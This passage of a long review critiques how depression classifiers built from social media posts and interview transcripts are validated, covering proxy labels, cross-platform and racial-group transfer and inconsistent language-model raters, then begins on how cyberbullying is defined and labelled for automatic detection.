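| Hospital topic | hospital, pain, surgery | 0.20 |
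| First-person singular list | I, me, my | 0.19 |
| Sadness list | miss, lost, alone | 0.17 |
| Tears topic | tears, cry, pain | 0.15 |
| Negative emotion list | smh, hate | 0.14 |
| Loneliness topic | miss, much, baby | 0.14 |
| Hostility topic | hate, ugh | 0.12 |
| Anxiety list | scared, upset, worry | 0.08 |

All of these coefficients are small. A coefficient of 0.17 means that patients who used sad words one standard deviation more than average had roughly a 23% chance of a later diagnosis, compared with 17% for the whole sample. The coefficients can't be added together, since many of the same words appear in several rows. The link with anxiety words was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

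Emotion helps prediction, but no more than pronouns do, and the hospital topic is as strong a predictor as either. Every control was also an emergency patient, so the topic doesn't simply identify people who have been to an emergency department, but it may identify people who go to hospital more often. They have more chances to have depression recorded, so the classifier may partly be predicting who gets a diagnosis rather than who is ill.

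The choice of dates makes this problem worse. A diagnosis usually enters the record when a patient sees a doctor, so a depressed patient's posts lead up to a medical visit, while most of her controls had no visit on that date. People may well post more about pain and hospitals as a visit approaches, which would also help explain why the AUC rose towards the diagnosis. The researchers left out the last 24 hours in that analysis, but people are often unwell for more than a day before they see a doctor. Choosing controls who had a medical visit on a similar date, and the same number of earlier visits, would separate the two explanations.

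### Two earlier designs

An earlier Twitter study, *Predicting Depression via Social Media* (De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues, 2013), did measure how much emotion contributes by itself. The researchers paid online workers 90 cents each to fill in the CES-D, a 20-question depression scale, and used a second questionnaire to weed out careless answers. Of the 1,583 participants, 637 shared their Twitter accounts, and the final sample was 476. The researchers counted the 171 people who scored above 22 out of 60 as depressed and the other 305 as not depressed.

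The comparison group is odd because, by the paper's account, all 476 people had reported a diagnosis of depression that began in the previous year or so. If so, the classifier separated people who still had symptoms from people who had few. The tweets also came from different periods, the year before reported onset for the depressed group and the year before the survey for the comparison group.

The researchers trained a separate classifier on each kind of information. The emotion classifier used LIWC's counts of positive and negative words, along with word ratings for how intense and how controlled an emotion is.

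| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, education and income | 51% |
| Posting activity | 55% |
| Network of contacts | 61% |
| Emotion | 64% |
| Linguistic style, such as pronouns | 68% |
| Words associated with depression | 69% |
| Everything, condensed | 72% |

If the test had the same proportions as the full sample, 171 cases out of 476, emotion alone seems to add nothing, because a program that called everybody "not depressed" would also be right 64% of the time. But the published figures don't quite fit those proportions. The best classifier's precision of 0.74 and recall of 0.63 would give an accuracy of 79%, higher than reported. The precision and recall fit a test with equal numbers in both groups much better. Guessing would score 50% on such a test, so emotion would be of some use. The ranking of the features is probably more reliable than the comparison with 64%,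 and it puts emotion below style and vocabulary.

Some signs of depression differed between the two studies. Depressed Twitter users posted 38% less than the others, whereas the depressed emergency patients had written more than their controls (a median of about 10,700 words against 6,900). Depressed Twitter users also posted more at night, but the time of posting was almost useless for predicting depression in the hospital study. Pronouns and negative emotion words were linked to depression in the same direction in both studies. For "I" and similar words, Eichstaedt and colleagues cite a pooled correlation with depression of 0.13 across many studies, a consistent but small link.

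The self-declared diagnoses gave better results. With 5,728 randomly chosen users as controls, Coppersmith and colleagues detected 48% of the depressed users at a false positive rate of 10%, and 68% at 20%. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.8. Depression may be easier to detect in people who tweet about their diagnosis, partly because some of their tweets are about the illness. But some of the random users must have been depressed too, which would have made the classifier look slightly worse than it was.

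### Scoring symptoms instead of people

Much recent work labels single posts or sentences. Gulino and Petrucci tested language models on DepressionEmo, a set of about 6,000 Reddit posts that human readers had labelled. The best model came close to the best trained classifier even when rare emotions counted as much as common ones (an F1 of 0.70 against 0.76). With all the emotions pooled, it scored 0.75, against 0.61 to 0.66 for older trained methods that use word counts. The models were small enough to run on the researchers' own computers, so larger commercial ones might match the best trained classifier.

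About 43% of posts on the depression forum scored at the level the researchers call severe depression, compared with 3% on the anxiety forum. Sadness, emptiness, hopelessness and worthlessness tended to occur in the same posts, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.53, and the researchers take this as support for a single underlying state of depressive distress. But the model labeled all eight emotions in one response, so some of the correlation may come from a tendency to mark several negative emotions together.

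At least four of the nine DSM-5 symptoms of depression, including poor sleep, appetite changes, tiredness and trouble concentrating, are not emotions. In *Candidate Generation and Definition-Guided Verification for Sentence-Level Depression Symptom Recognition*, Li, Barata and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models to detect each symptom in sentences from Reddit. They used 1,767 labelled sentences and kept all sentences from the same post in either the training set or the test set, so that no model was tested on a post it had partly seen in training.

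The first model identified the symptom a sentence was about with 93% accuracy on 324 test sentences. A DeepSeek model given only instructions reached 81%. A second model classified whether the writer had the symptom, which is harder because people also write that they are sleeping well again or that they used to feel worthless. Its accuracy was 78%, hardly better than the roughly 76% of another model in the study that predicted "present" almost every time. The second model's F1 was 0.45 for sentences where the symptom was absent.

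A program meant to fill in a PHQ-9 from someone's posts can find the sentences about sleep quite reliably, but it often can't tell whether the writer has a sleep problem. The labels also ignore how long a symptom lasted and how severe it was, as Li, Barata and colleagues point out, and a diagnosis depends on both.

### Language models and interviews

People may never mention their sleep or appetite in a post, but an interviewer can ask about them. Many studies therefore use interview transcripts, and most of those use the same ones. In *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found that 73 of the 129 results they reviewed came from the DAIC collection or its extensions. The best-known part, DAIC-WOZ, has 189 interviews conducted by an on-screen character and labelled using the PHQ-8.

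Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dep-LLM*, gave these interviews to several commercial language models without any training examples. They also built a method of their own around Gemma 3, a much smaller open model. It sorts each transcript into themes such as family, work and medical history, has the model weigh the evidence for and against depression under each, and gives more weight to the answers that the model was more certain of. The published scores imply a test set of 47 interviews, 14 of them with depressed people, and from them one can work out the number of errors:

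| System | Depressed people flagged (of 14) | Others flagged (of 33) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12 | 12 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 9 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 7 | 0.79 |
| MentalBERT, trained on these interviews | 9 | 6 | 0.77 |
| Dep-LLM | 10 | 3 | 0.85 |
| Flagging nobody | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

Dep-LLM has the highest accuracy. It missed two more depressed people than GPT-5.5 but raised far fewer false flags. It classified three more of the 47 interviews correctly than Claude Opus 4.6 did. The researchers tried their method with 21 open models and included the one that did best on this test in the comparison, which favours their method. On a second set of 56 interviews, Dep-LLM classified one more correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro did (an accuracy of 0.75 against 0.73), and flagging nobody would have scored 0.70.

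Because the test is so small and dozens of research groups have adjusted their methods to it, small differences between systems mean very little. It seems safe to say that commercial models from the first half of 2026 can identify most depressed people from an interview without being trained for the task, and that they wrongly flag a fifth to a third of people who aren't depressed.

### Accuracy across studies

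Three recent meta-analyses have pooled the results of many studies. Fisher and colleagues left out studies that used only social media, partly because in many of them the depression labels came from someone reading the same posts that the classifier then had to judge. Across the remaining studies, the pooled accuracy was 0.80 and the pooled AUC 0.79. Accuracy was highest for clinical interviews, at 0.84, and lower for answers to open-ended questions, at 0.75. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of non-cases correctly left unflagged, was only 0.71 in the 16 studies where it could be calculated. It is the better guide because a classifier can't raise it by favouring the larger group.

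*Text-Based Depression Prediction on Social Media Using Machine Learning* (Phiri, Makowa and colleagues, 2025) covers 36 social media studies and expresses each result as a correlation between prediction and label. The average correlation was 0.63. It was 0.47 in the 16 studies that based their labels on a questionnaire or diagnostic criteria, and 0.72 in the 20 that used self-declared diagnoses or did not explain their labels. If the groups with and without depression are equal in size and their scores follow bell curves, the last two correlations correspond to AUCs of about 0.77 and 0.93.

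The studies with weaker labels report much better results, probably because their labels depend on what people write, which makes the task easier. Studies of private platforms such as Facebook had an average of 0.37, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.71, which is close to the emergency department study's result. But Phiri and colleagues had only five such studies. Researchers who need people's permission to see private posts can also ask them to fill in a questionnaire, so the difference between platforms may be due to the labels. Both reviews also took the best result from any study that tried several methods, so their averages are probably too high.

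Zhang and colleagues accepted only clinicians' diagnoses or the PHQ-9 as labels. Of the 451 studies they considered in full, they rejected 253 because of their labels. The 15 classifiers they included had an average correlation of 0.605. The correlation in a new study could be expected to fall anywhere from 0.14 to 0.85, which is from weak to strong.

Classifiers did better with clinicians' diagnoses (0.69) than with questionnaires (0.50), but these studies don't show whether the label or the kind of language made the difference. In Zhang and colleagues' table, seven of the eight classifiers with clinicians' diagnoses used transcribed speech, mostly from interviews, while all seven with questionnaires used written text. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the source of the label is decisive. One of the 15 classifiers resembles the use that most people have in mind. It used social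 media posts from 749 people, 9% of whom were depressed according to a questionnaire, and flagged 57% of the depressed people and 23% of everyone else.

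## Testing whether a depression classifier measures depression

Most researchers train a classifier on some of the people in a dataset and test it on the others. A good score shows only that the classifier can reproduce the dataset's labels, perhaps by detecting a habit of writing openly about mental illness. To find out whether it detects depression, a reviewer has to change the people, the platform, the wording or the software and see whether the results hold.

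Early studies paid little attention to whether their classifiers measured depression. Chancellor and De Choudhury (2020), in *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media*, reviewed 75 studies published between 2013 and 2018, about half of them on depression. Twenty-five identified people with a condition by the communities they belonged to or the accounts they followed. Seventeen used people's own announcements, and one used diagnostic codes from medical records. The reviewers found no discussion in any of the studies of which kind of label suited the condition, and 33 studies accepted their first set of labels without checking them. De Choudhury, who led the 2013 Twitter study, has since listed the clinical and theoretical validity of such models among the questions that this early work raised.

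### Testing on diagnosed patients

Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, trained classifiers on three kinds of proxy label and tested them all on people whom clinicians had diagnosed. They studied schizophrenia, not depression. One classifier was trained on 861 Twitter users who followed a schizophrenia support organisation, and another on 412 users who had tweeted that they had a diagnosis. The third was trained on 153 users whose announcements two psychiatrists judged genuine after reading each tweet with the ten before and the ten after it. The controls were users who had not mentioned schizophrenia and had similar numbers of posts and followers.

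The researchers also collected Facebook or Twitter archives from 88 patients with schizophrenia and 55 healthy people, all examined by clinicians. They trained a fourth classifier on about 80% of this group and tested all four classifiers on the remaining 20 patients and 9 healthy people.

| Training labels | AUC within its own data | AUC on the patient test | Patients flagged (of 20) | Healthy people flagged (of 9) |
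|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a support organisation | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Announced a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Announcement checked by psychiatrists | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Diagnosed patients | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The classifier trained on followers did best within its own data and worst on the patients. Its AUC of 0.20 on the patients is worse than chance: in four out of five pairs of a patient and a healthy person, it gave the healthy person the higher depression score.

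This happened because the classifier treated "mental health", "stigma", "help" and "thanks" as signs of schizophrenia, and swear words as signs of health. People who follow a support organisation include charities, clinicians and relatives, who write a lot about mental health and presumably swear less in those conversations. The patients seldom wrote about their illness, and some of them swore. One healthy participant got a high score because of the word "mental" in a post about taking a "mental screenshot" of some notes. Psychiatrists had checked the announcements and removed jokes and doubtful cases, but the classifier still learned how people write when they are open about their illness on Twitter.

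The test included 29 people, so the figures are rough. The standard formula for the uncertainty of an AUC gives a range of about 0.01 to 0.39 for the follower classifier, 0.28 to 0.74 for the one with checked announcements, and 0.67 to 0.97 for the one trained on patients. The follower classifier was therefore reliably worse than chance and the patient classifier reliably better. The two classifiers based on announcements could have been anywhere from poor to mediocre.

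The study shows that classifiers trained on proxy labels can fail badly on patients, but it can't show how much of the failure came from the labels and how much from the platform. All the proxy labels came from Twitter, while 99% of the patient group's posts came from Facebook, mostly from private accounts. The fourth classifier had the advantage of learning from the same platform as the test, and from people recruited in the same way. Ernala and colleagues argue that the platforms were comparable because the average meaning of the words on each, as represented by a language model, was very similar (0.98 out of 1 for patients). But by a similar measure, the users who announced a diagnosis were also 0.98 similar to the patients, and the classifier trained on them still failed.

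Depression researchers use the same kinds of proxy label, so their classifiers may also learn how supporters and advocates write. The problem may be smaller because depression is far more common than schizophrenia. More of the people who follow a depression account will have the condition, and those who announce a diagnosis are probably less unusual. Still, the results that Phiri and colleagues pooled were best where the labels were weakest, which is consistent with the same problem.

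### Changing the platform and removing giveaway words

In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) trained depression classifiers on data from some social media platforms and found that performance fell substantially when they tested them on others. They also found several unreliable differences between depressed users and controls that can make a classifier look better than it is. For example, if the depressed users' posts came mainly from 2020 and the controls' from 2016, a classifier could separate the groups by looking for the word "lockdown", but that would fail on any dataset that covered a single year.

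The most obvious clue a classifier can use is the name of the illness. People who post on an anxiety forum are likely to write "anxiety" there, so a classifier can recognise them by that word without learning anything about how anxious people write. Utsa (2026), in *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features*, tested for this with 286,994 Reddit posts, half from anxiety forums and half from general ones such as r/AskReddit. Words like "anxiety" and "panic", or the names of medicines, appeared in 72% of the anxiety posts and 0.7% of the others. When Utsa replaced all these terms with a neutral marker and retrained the classifier, its F1 fell only from 0.893 to 0.887.

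This test is weaker than it seems, because the classifier was never given the words themselves. It used 13 numbers for each post: six sentiment scores, two measures of how often the writer used "I" and similar words, and five measures of the text's form, such as length and punctuation. Removing "panic" could change a sentiment score slightly, but the classifier didn't count that word. The test would be much more demanding for Eichstaedt and colleagues' Facebook classifier, which counted thousands of words and phrases.

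Most of the high F1 probably comes from a difference in how people use the forums. They describe their own troubles on an anxiety forum and ask strangers questions on r/AskReddit. The "I" measures alone gave an F1 of 0.870, compared with 0.786 for sentiment alone. But someone describing a leaking boiler on a home repair forum also often writes "I" and "my". Controls from forums where people describe other personal problems would show whether these words indicate anxiety or only that people are writing about themselves.

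Utsa also split the data by author, so that no one's posts appeared in both the training and the test data. Otherwise a classifier can learn a person's writing style and use it to predict which forum they belong to. Splitting the posts at random raised the F1 by only about 0.7 percentage points, perhaps because most of the anxious users had written only one or two posts. However, the control posts had no reliable user identifiers, so the separation is certain only for the anxious half of the data.

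To check its features outside Reddit, Utsa measured them in 35 clinical interviews from the DAIC-WOZ collection, 17 of them with people who scored high on the PHQ-8, which measures depression rather than anxiety. Nine of 12 features differed between the groups in the same direction as on Reddit. If the features were independent, nine or more would match by chance about 7% of the time, and these features overlap, which makes a chance match more likely. Only three features, all sentiment scores, differed significantly in both places. The rate of "I" words, the classifier's most important feature on Reddit, differed in the same direction in the interviews, but not significantly. This is modest evidence that distressed people use more negative language in both settings. Utsa reports no result for the classifier itself on the interviews.

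### Telling depression from loneliness and trauma

Even a classifier that works on several platforms may be responding to distress in general. *Head versus heart* surveyed 2,986 American adults with the PHQ-9 and three questions about loneliness, and analysed about 3.5 million of their Facebook posts. Loneliness was associated with 31 of LIWC's word categories, and 27 of those were also associated with depression. The shared categories included sadness, anger, anxiety, health and "I". Nobody could tell from a high count in these categories alone whether a person was depressed, lonely or both.

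Lonely people are often depressed, and the two questionnaires correlated at 0.55, so some overlap is to be expected. The researchers therefore looked at loneliness among people with the same depression score. The links with negative emotion, illness and "I" disappeared, though lonelier people still used fewer words like "we" and "family", and more words of uncertainty and reasoning. When the researchers instead held loneliness constant, the links between language and depression remained. Emotion words therefore seem to go with depression more than with loneliness, which counts in the classifiers' favour. But this adjustment requires scores from both questionnaires, which a program that reads posts doesn't have.

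In the same data, the best predictions of PHQ-9 scores from Facebook language alone correlated with the real scores at only 0.31 and explained about 10% of the variation between people. Age and gender alone reached 0.25, and adding them to the language raised its correlation only to 0.32. Answers to the three loneliness questions predicted PHQ-9 scores much better than years of posts did, though loneliness is a different problem from depression. They correlated with the scores at 0.55 and explained about 31% of the variation. People answered both questionnaires in the same survey, which probably raises that figure.

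Language models that rate interviews also have difficulty distinguishing depression from post-traumatic stress. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) tested 880 ways of having a language model rate depression in the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews. Only 4% produced scores that tracked people's depression questionnaires significantly more closely than their post-traumatic stress questionnaires. The two questionnaires were so highly correlated (0.84) that even a perfect rater of depression might have had trouble showing a difference.

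Part of the problem is the questionnaires used as reference measures. Shani and Stade (2025), in *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research*, cite evidence that questionnaires meant for depression may pick up anxiety or general distress instead. They also note that the PHQ-9, designed for general medical practice, wrongly identifies many people in specialist mental health clinics as depressed. A classifier that learns to predict questionnaire answers will reproduce these errors, and checking it against the same questionnaire can't reveal them.

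### Sad memories and happy ones

Signs of depression in writing may also depend on the topic. Tuck, Zhu and Thompson (2026), in *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives*, randomly assigned 457 students to write for three minutes about the saddest or the happiest experience they could think of, while listening to matching music. The students also filled in a questionnaire about depressive symptoms, and LIWC counted the words in their writing.

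Among students who wrote about a sad memory, those with more depressive symptoms used more negative words (a correlation of 0.17) and more "I" words (0.15). Among those who wrote about a happy memory, the correlations were 0.03 and −0.05, neither distinguishable from zero. The researchers assigned the subject, so students with more symptoms could not choose a gloomier one, as people can on social media. The correlations therefore reflect a slight difference in how these students told a sad story.

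The contrast between sad and happy memories should be replicated before anyone relies on it. Its p-values were 0.036 and 0.037, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and the researchers tested four features, which raises the chance of a false positive. If the contrast holds up, it would make screening on social media harder, because people often present themselves in a good light there. A depressed man's holiday captions would be as cheerful as other people's, and these word counts would detect no subtler difference, so a low depression score from cheerful posts would be almost no evidence that he was well.

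### Testing across racial groups

A classifier can also work well on average but barely work for one group. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) recruited Black and White Americans through a survey company, asked them to fill in the PHQ-9, and collected their Facebook posts with consent. Only about a fifth of the original sample was Black, so the researchers matched participants by age and gender to get two groups of 434. The groups had written similar amounts, with a median of about 12,600 words for Black participants and 14,300 for White participants.

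Among White participants, those with more severe depression used "I" and similar words more. Among Black participants there was no such link, although they used these words more often overall and their use varied about as much as White participants' did. Rai and colleagues note that an earlier study, *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021), had also found first-person pronouns to be unrelated to depression among people of colour. They also examined 23 negative-emotion topics that were linked to depression in the whole sample. Five of these, including worthlessness, self-criticism and despair, were linked to depression only among White participants. For the other 18, the difference between the groups was not significant.

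The researchers then trained one model on each group's posts to predict PHQ-9 scores, and tested each model on people from both groups whose posts it had not seen. These are the correlations between predicted and actual scores:

| Model trained on posts by | White participants | Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The predictions explained at most about 15% of the variation in White participants' scores and less than 2% in Black participants' scores. The gap is too large to be chance, because the ranges around the two correlations don't overlap. With 434 people, the range is about 0.31 to 0.47 for White participants' correlation of 0.39 and about 0.03 to 0.22 for Black participants' correlation of 0.13.

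A shortage of Black participants in the training data, a common cause of such gaps, doesn't explain why the models worked worse for them. The two models learned from equal numbers of people, and training on Black participants' own posts did not help. The PHQ-9 probably doesn't work differently for the two groups either, since Rai and colleagues cite two studies that found it measures depression in the same way across races. Their claim that matching ruled out other explanations is too strong, because they matched participants on age and gender but not on income, education or how freely they discuss their troubles on Facebook. In Science News' *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts*, Rai says that the team repeated the experiment many times, thinking that they had made a mistake.

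### The dispute over the result

In a letter to the same journal, *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) argues that the result may reflect the use of Facebook posts more than how Black people express depression. Posts are public, and many people consider it taboo to disclose mental illness. De Freitas expects Black people to be especially careful in public because depression can be linked to experiences of prejudice and racism. Text messages, everyday conversations and therapy sessions would provide longer and franker material. De Freitas also notes that BERT, the language model in the study, was trained on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, whereas newer models have been trained on hundreds of billions of words from across the internet, probably including much more writing by Black people.

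Stigma plausibly makes people hold back in public posts. Everybody faces some stigma, though, so this explains the gap only if Black participants held back more than White participants, which neither side has measured. Comparing the same people's public posts with their private messages would test whether they did.

The age of the language model can't be the whole explanation, because Rai and colleagues also built models without BERT, and these did slightly better than the BERT versions in both groups. The models without BERT used counts of words, phrases, LIWC categories and topics, and they produced the correlations in the table. A current language model might still recognise expressions that both methods missed, but we can't tell from this study.

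De Freitas also treats the idea that depression may not show in Black people's language as the study's main explanation. Rai and colleagues offer it as one of two possibilities, the other being that depression shows in ways they did not examine, such as different kinds of words or the tone and speed of speech. They don't appear to have published a reply to the letter, but the two sides do not disagree much. Rai told Penn Today that Black people may not show signs of depression on social media because of perceived stigma, or that researchers may need more data to learn the patterns. Whichever explanation is right, if a clinic used such a classifier today, its screening of Black patients would be close to guesswork.

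### Changing the rater

A 1971 study found that American and British psychiatrists who watched the same videotaped interviews disagreed about the diagnosis. Psychiatry responded with explicit criteria and structured interviews. Lin recounts this history and asks whether language models have brought the problem back, since someone has to choose the model, write the prompt and decide how to turn its answer into a score.

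Each of Lin's 880 "raters" is one combination of such choices. The combinations vary the model (11 openly available ones), the wording of the request (five versions), the format of the answer, and whether the model sees the whole conversation or only the patient's words. Every rater scored all 189 interviews for the symptoms in the PHQ-8, and Lin compared the scores with the patients' own answers. The choice of model accounted for 30% of the variation in scores, compared with 10.5% for consistent differences between patients.

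This sounds worse than it is, because much of the variation comes from models that rate everyone too high or too low. Lin compares them to a bathroom scale with its zero in the wrong place, which can still rank people correctly by weight. But the misplaced zero matters a great deal once a clinic has to decide whom to flag. Typical versions of two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, had almost the same AUC, 0.81 and 0.80. Out of 100 people like those in the interviews, 30 would count as depressed on the PHQ-8:

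| Model | People flagged | Depressed people flagged (of 30) | Others flagged (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 80 | 29 | 51 |

Trivial choices had similar effects. Some raters answered with letters, where A meant that the patient had a symptom "not at all" and D meant "nearly every day". Reversing the order of the letters changed the share of patients flagged by a median of 21 percentage points. On average, two randomly chosen raters with AUCs of at least 0.70 made different flagging decisions for 40% of the patients.

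Most of that disagreement arose because raters flagged different numbers of people, which a clinic can correct. Lin took 40 patients with known PHQ-8 results, set each rater's threshold so that it flagged the right proportion of them, and tested it on the rest. Accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement between raters fell from 40% to 20%. Flagging nobody would have been right about 70% of the time, so the raters did worse than that before the correction and only slightly better after it. The remaining disagreement is about which people to flag, and is harder to fix. When Lin allowed every rater the same number of flags, two raters still differed on 18% of patients, and three in ten of the people one rater flagged were not flagged by the other.

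A careful clinic would not choose some of the 880 raters, but 44 that Lin considered clinically defensible, regardless of accuracy, disagreed on 31% of patients at the usual threshold. The main findings also held when Lin applied the same analysis to 86 new interviews. The larger models in the study ranked patients better than the smaller ones but were no better at flagging the right number. Lin did not test the leading commercial models, which may be more consistent. However, in a test by Lyu and colleagues that used some of the same interviews, GPT-5.5 flagged a third more people than Claude Opus 4.6 did, so the problem probably persists.

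Lin's results also cast doubt on the common practice of judging such ratings by how well a model's answers about the eight symptoms agree with one another. In a questionnaire, such agreement is a sign of reliability. The raters scored very well on this measure, but their scores were unrelated to how well they identified depressed people. A model can answer consistently by basing all eight ratings on one overall judgment of the patient, even if that judgment is wrong. Agreement between a model's answers to differently worded requests was a better guide to accuracy, because a model whose answers change with the wording is less likely to be right.

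### What a sound validation would contain

A convincing study would recruit from everyone the classifier is meant for. If a clinic wants to screen its patients, the study should include those who are lonely, bereaved, anxious or already taking antidepressants, because a classifier is most likely to confuse these people with depressed ones. Eichstaedt and colleagues excluded some people in these groups.

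A clinician who has not seen the classifier's output should then interview each person. Shani and Stade recommend recording how severe the depression is instead of a yes or no, since symptoms vary by degree and people near the cut-off can cross it from one week to the next. They also suggest analysing individual symptoms, because two people diagnosed with major depression may have no symptoms in common. The researchers should measure anxiety and other common conditions in the same people, to check whether the classifier's scores follow depression more closely than those conditions.

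The posts should come from a fixed period before the interview. *Then and Now* (2022) notes that researchers commonly attach a single self-declared diagnosis to posts from periods of varying length, without examining how this affects what a classifier learns. Depression comes and goes, so a woman who announced a diagnosis in 2019 may have been well for most of the years her posts cover.

The researchers should settle the model, the instructions and the threshold before they see any results. They should also fix the exact model version and the software that runs it, because a median of 21% of the decisions changed when Lin ran Qwen2.5 7B in a compressed form with different software. A software update should therefore count as a new classifier that needs its own test.

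The comparison should include simple alternatives in the same people, such as the PHQ-9. Even age and gender did nearly as well as Facebook language in *Head versus heart*, so a classifier has to beat them clearly to be useful.

Such a study would need many more people than most of those described so far. To estimate a recall of 70% to within ten percentage points either way, researchers need about 80 depressed people. If one person in ten is depressed, they must interview about 800 people, and about 800 more for each further group whose results they want to report separately. They should also report the details others need to repeat the work. Chancellor and De Choudhury looked for five basic details: the number of people or posts, the number of features, the algorithm, the method of testing and the performance. Only 32 of the 75 studies gave all five.

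Few research groups can afford 800 clinical interviews. Shani and Stade acknowledge this and advise researchers to go one step beyond what they had planned, for instance by interviewing a small part of a sample that otherwise relies on proxy labels. Even a small check can reveal that a classifier is badly wrong. Ernala and colleagues had only 29 people in their test, but that was enough to show that the classifier that had done best on its own data did badly on theirs.

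## Detecting cyberbullying: definition, labels, emotion features and transfer

Bullying happens between people, unlike depression, which is a condition of one person. Software that detects bullying therefore has to assess a relationship from the messages people exchange, and the anger in any single message is a poor indicator of that relationship.

### An angry message and a polite one

In an invented group chat for a school class, Omar beats Ben at a video game, and Ben writes, "I hate you, you're dead tomorrow." Omar sends a laughing face and offers a rematch at eight. The same evening Chloe writes, "So sorry Priya, the table only seats eight! Next time x", and seven classmates add a heart. Chloe has announced four parties in the chat this term and left out only Priya each time.

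An emotion classifier would probably score Ben's message as anger and Chloe's as caring or remorse, but most people who knew the class would say Chloe is the bully.

Ziems, Vigfusson and Morstatter (2020), in *Aggressive, Repetitive, Intentional, Visible, and Imbalanced*, compared how earlier detection studies defined cyberbullying. Each definition used some, but not all, of the same five criteria.

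| Criterion | Ben to Omar | Chloe to Priya |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive language | Yes | No |
| Repetition | No | Yes, four times |
| Intent to harm | No, and Omar takes it as a joke | Very probably |
| Visibility among peers | No, only Omar replies | Yes, seven classmates react |
| Imbalance of power | No | Yes, eight against one |

The criteria of repetition, intent and imbalance of power come from Dan Olweus, a psychologist who studied bullying in schools. Researchers disagree about how well they apply online, and Van Hee, Jacobs and colleagues (2018) set out the objections in *Automatic Detection of Cyberbullying in Social Media Text*. Intent is harder to judge without a face or a tone of voice. Physical strength matters less online, and a bully's power may come from anonymity, technical skill or the near impossibility of removing a post once it has spread. Repetition is also hard to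 apply, because one humiliating photo can do lasting damage if hundreds of people share it.

Van Hee and colleagues therefore dropped the repetition and power criteria. They define cyberbullying as any content an individual publishes online that is aggressive or hurtful against a victim. Annotators can apply this definition to a single post, but it also covers a one-off insult between equals, which Olweus would have called a quarrel rather than bullying.

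Researchers also tend to treat cyberbullying as interchangeable with other kinds of abuse. *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* separates it from hate speech, which attacks a group for a characteristic such as religion or ethnicity, and from toxic language, which is rude enough to drive people out of a conversation. A single message can be hate speech or toxic language, so a classifier trained to detect them may work well and still miss bullying that develops over repeated messages.

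### Labelling messages or sessions

Showing annotators one message at a time is the cheapest way to build training data, but they can't see whether a hostile message is the first or the fourth. Annotators who label a whole session can see who started the hostility, who joined in and how the target responded.

Yi and Zubiaga (2022) audited the ten cyberbullying datasets that other researchers could obtain. Six consisted of sessions and four followed a rigorous definition, with only three doing both:

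| Dataset | Year | Sessions | Share labelled as bullying |
|---|---|---|---|
| MySpace | 2011 | 4,813 | 21% |
| Instagram | 2015 | 2,218 | 29% |
| Vine | 2015 | 970 | 31% |

The three good datasets contain about 8,000 sessions in total. The largest of the ten datasets has nearly 535,000 tweets, but it consists of isolated posts and lacks a rigorous definition of cyberbullying. The Instagram researchers collected more than three million sessions but could label only a tiny fraction of them. The three good datasets are also old. Teenagers' slang has changed since 2015, and Vine no longer exists.

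Session labels also have drawbacks. The Vine researchers included only videos with at least 15 comments, so that annotators had enough to judge. A school or platform that waited for 15 comments would often step in after the harm was done. A session label also doesn't identify the bully, and a public thread leaves out anything the same people wrote in private.

### Measuring the relationship

Ziems and colleagues labelled single tweets but showed annotators the surrounding thread and up to 15 recent messages from the tweet's author to the people in it. They started with 280,301 English tweets that mentioned another user and used a ready-made classifier for aggressive language to narrow these to 9,803. Three online workers then judged each tweet that was still available against the five criteria. After the researchers removed tweets with a missing thread or no identifiable target, 5,537 remained.

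Because of that filter, the sample can contain hardly any polite bullying, but it does show how often aggressive tweets are not bullying. The paper gives two figures for the share that most annotators considered cyberbullying, 10.5% of the aggressive tweets and 0.7% of all tweets. They can't both be right, since three quarters of the tweets were aggressive, but on either figure at least about nine in ten aggressive tweets were not bullying. Annotators' judgments of bullying correlated at 0.68 with intent to harm and at only 0.22 with aggressive language.

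The researchers then measured the relationship between each author and target. They counted how often each wrote to the other, how many contacts they shared, and how similar their past tweets were:

similarity = A · T ÷ (|A| × |T|)

Here A and T are lists of weighted word frequencies from the sender's and the target's past tweets. The result is 1 if the two use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. People who sent harmful tweets wrote to the target more often than other senders did and heard back much less. Aggressive tweets were less likely to be harmful when the two people's past tweets were similar, which would fit friends trading insults for fun.

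The next table compares a classifier that used only the text with one that used these relationships and the reactions in the thread. The last column gives the F1 score from flagging every tweet, calculated from the share of tweets that met each criterion.

| Criterion | Share of tweets | Text | Relationship and thread | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive language | 74.8% | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
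| Repetition | 6.6% | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Intent to harm | 16.1% | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Visibility among peers | 30.1% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Target more powerful | 34.3% | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Author more powerful | 3.1% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

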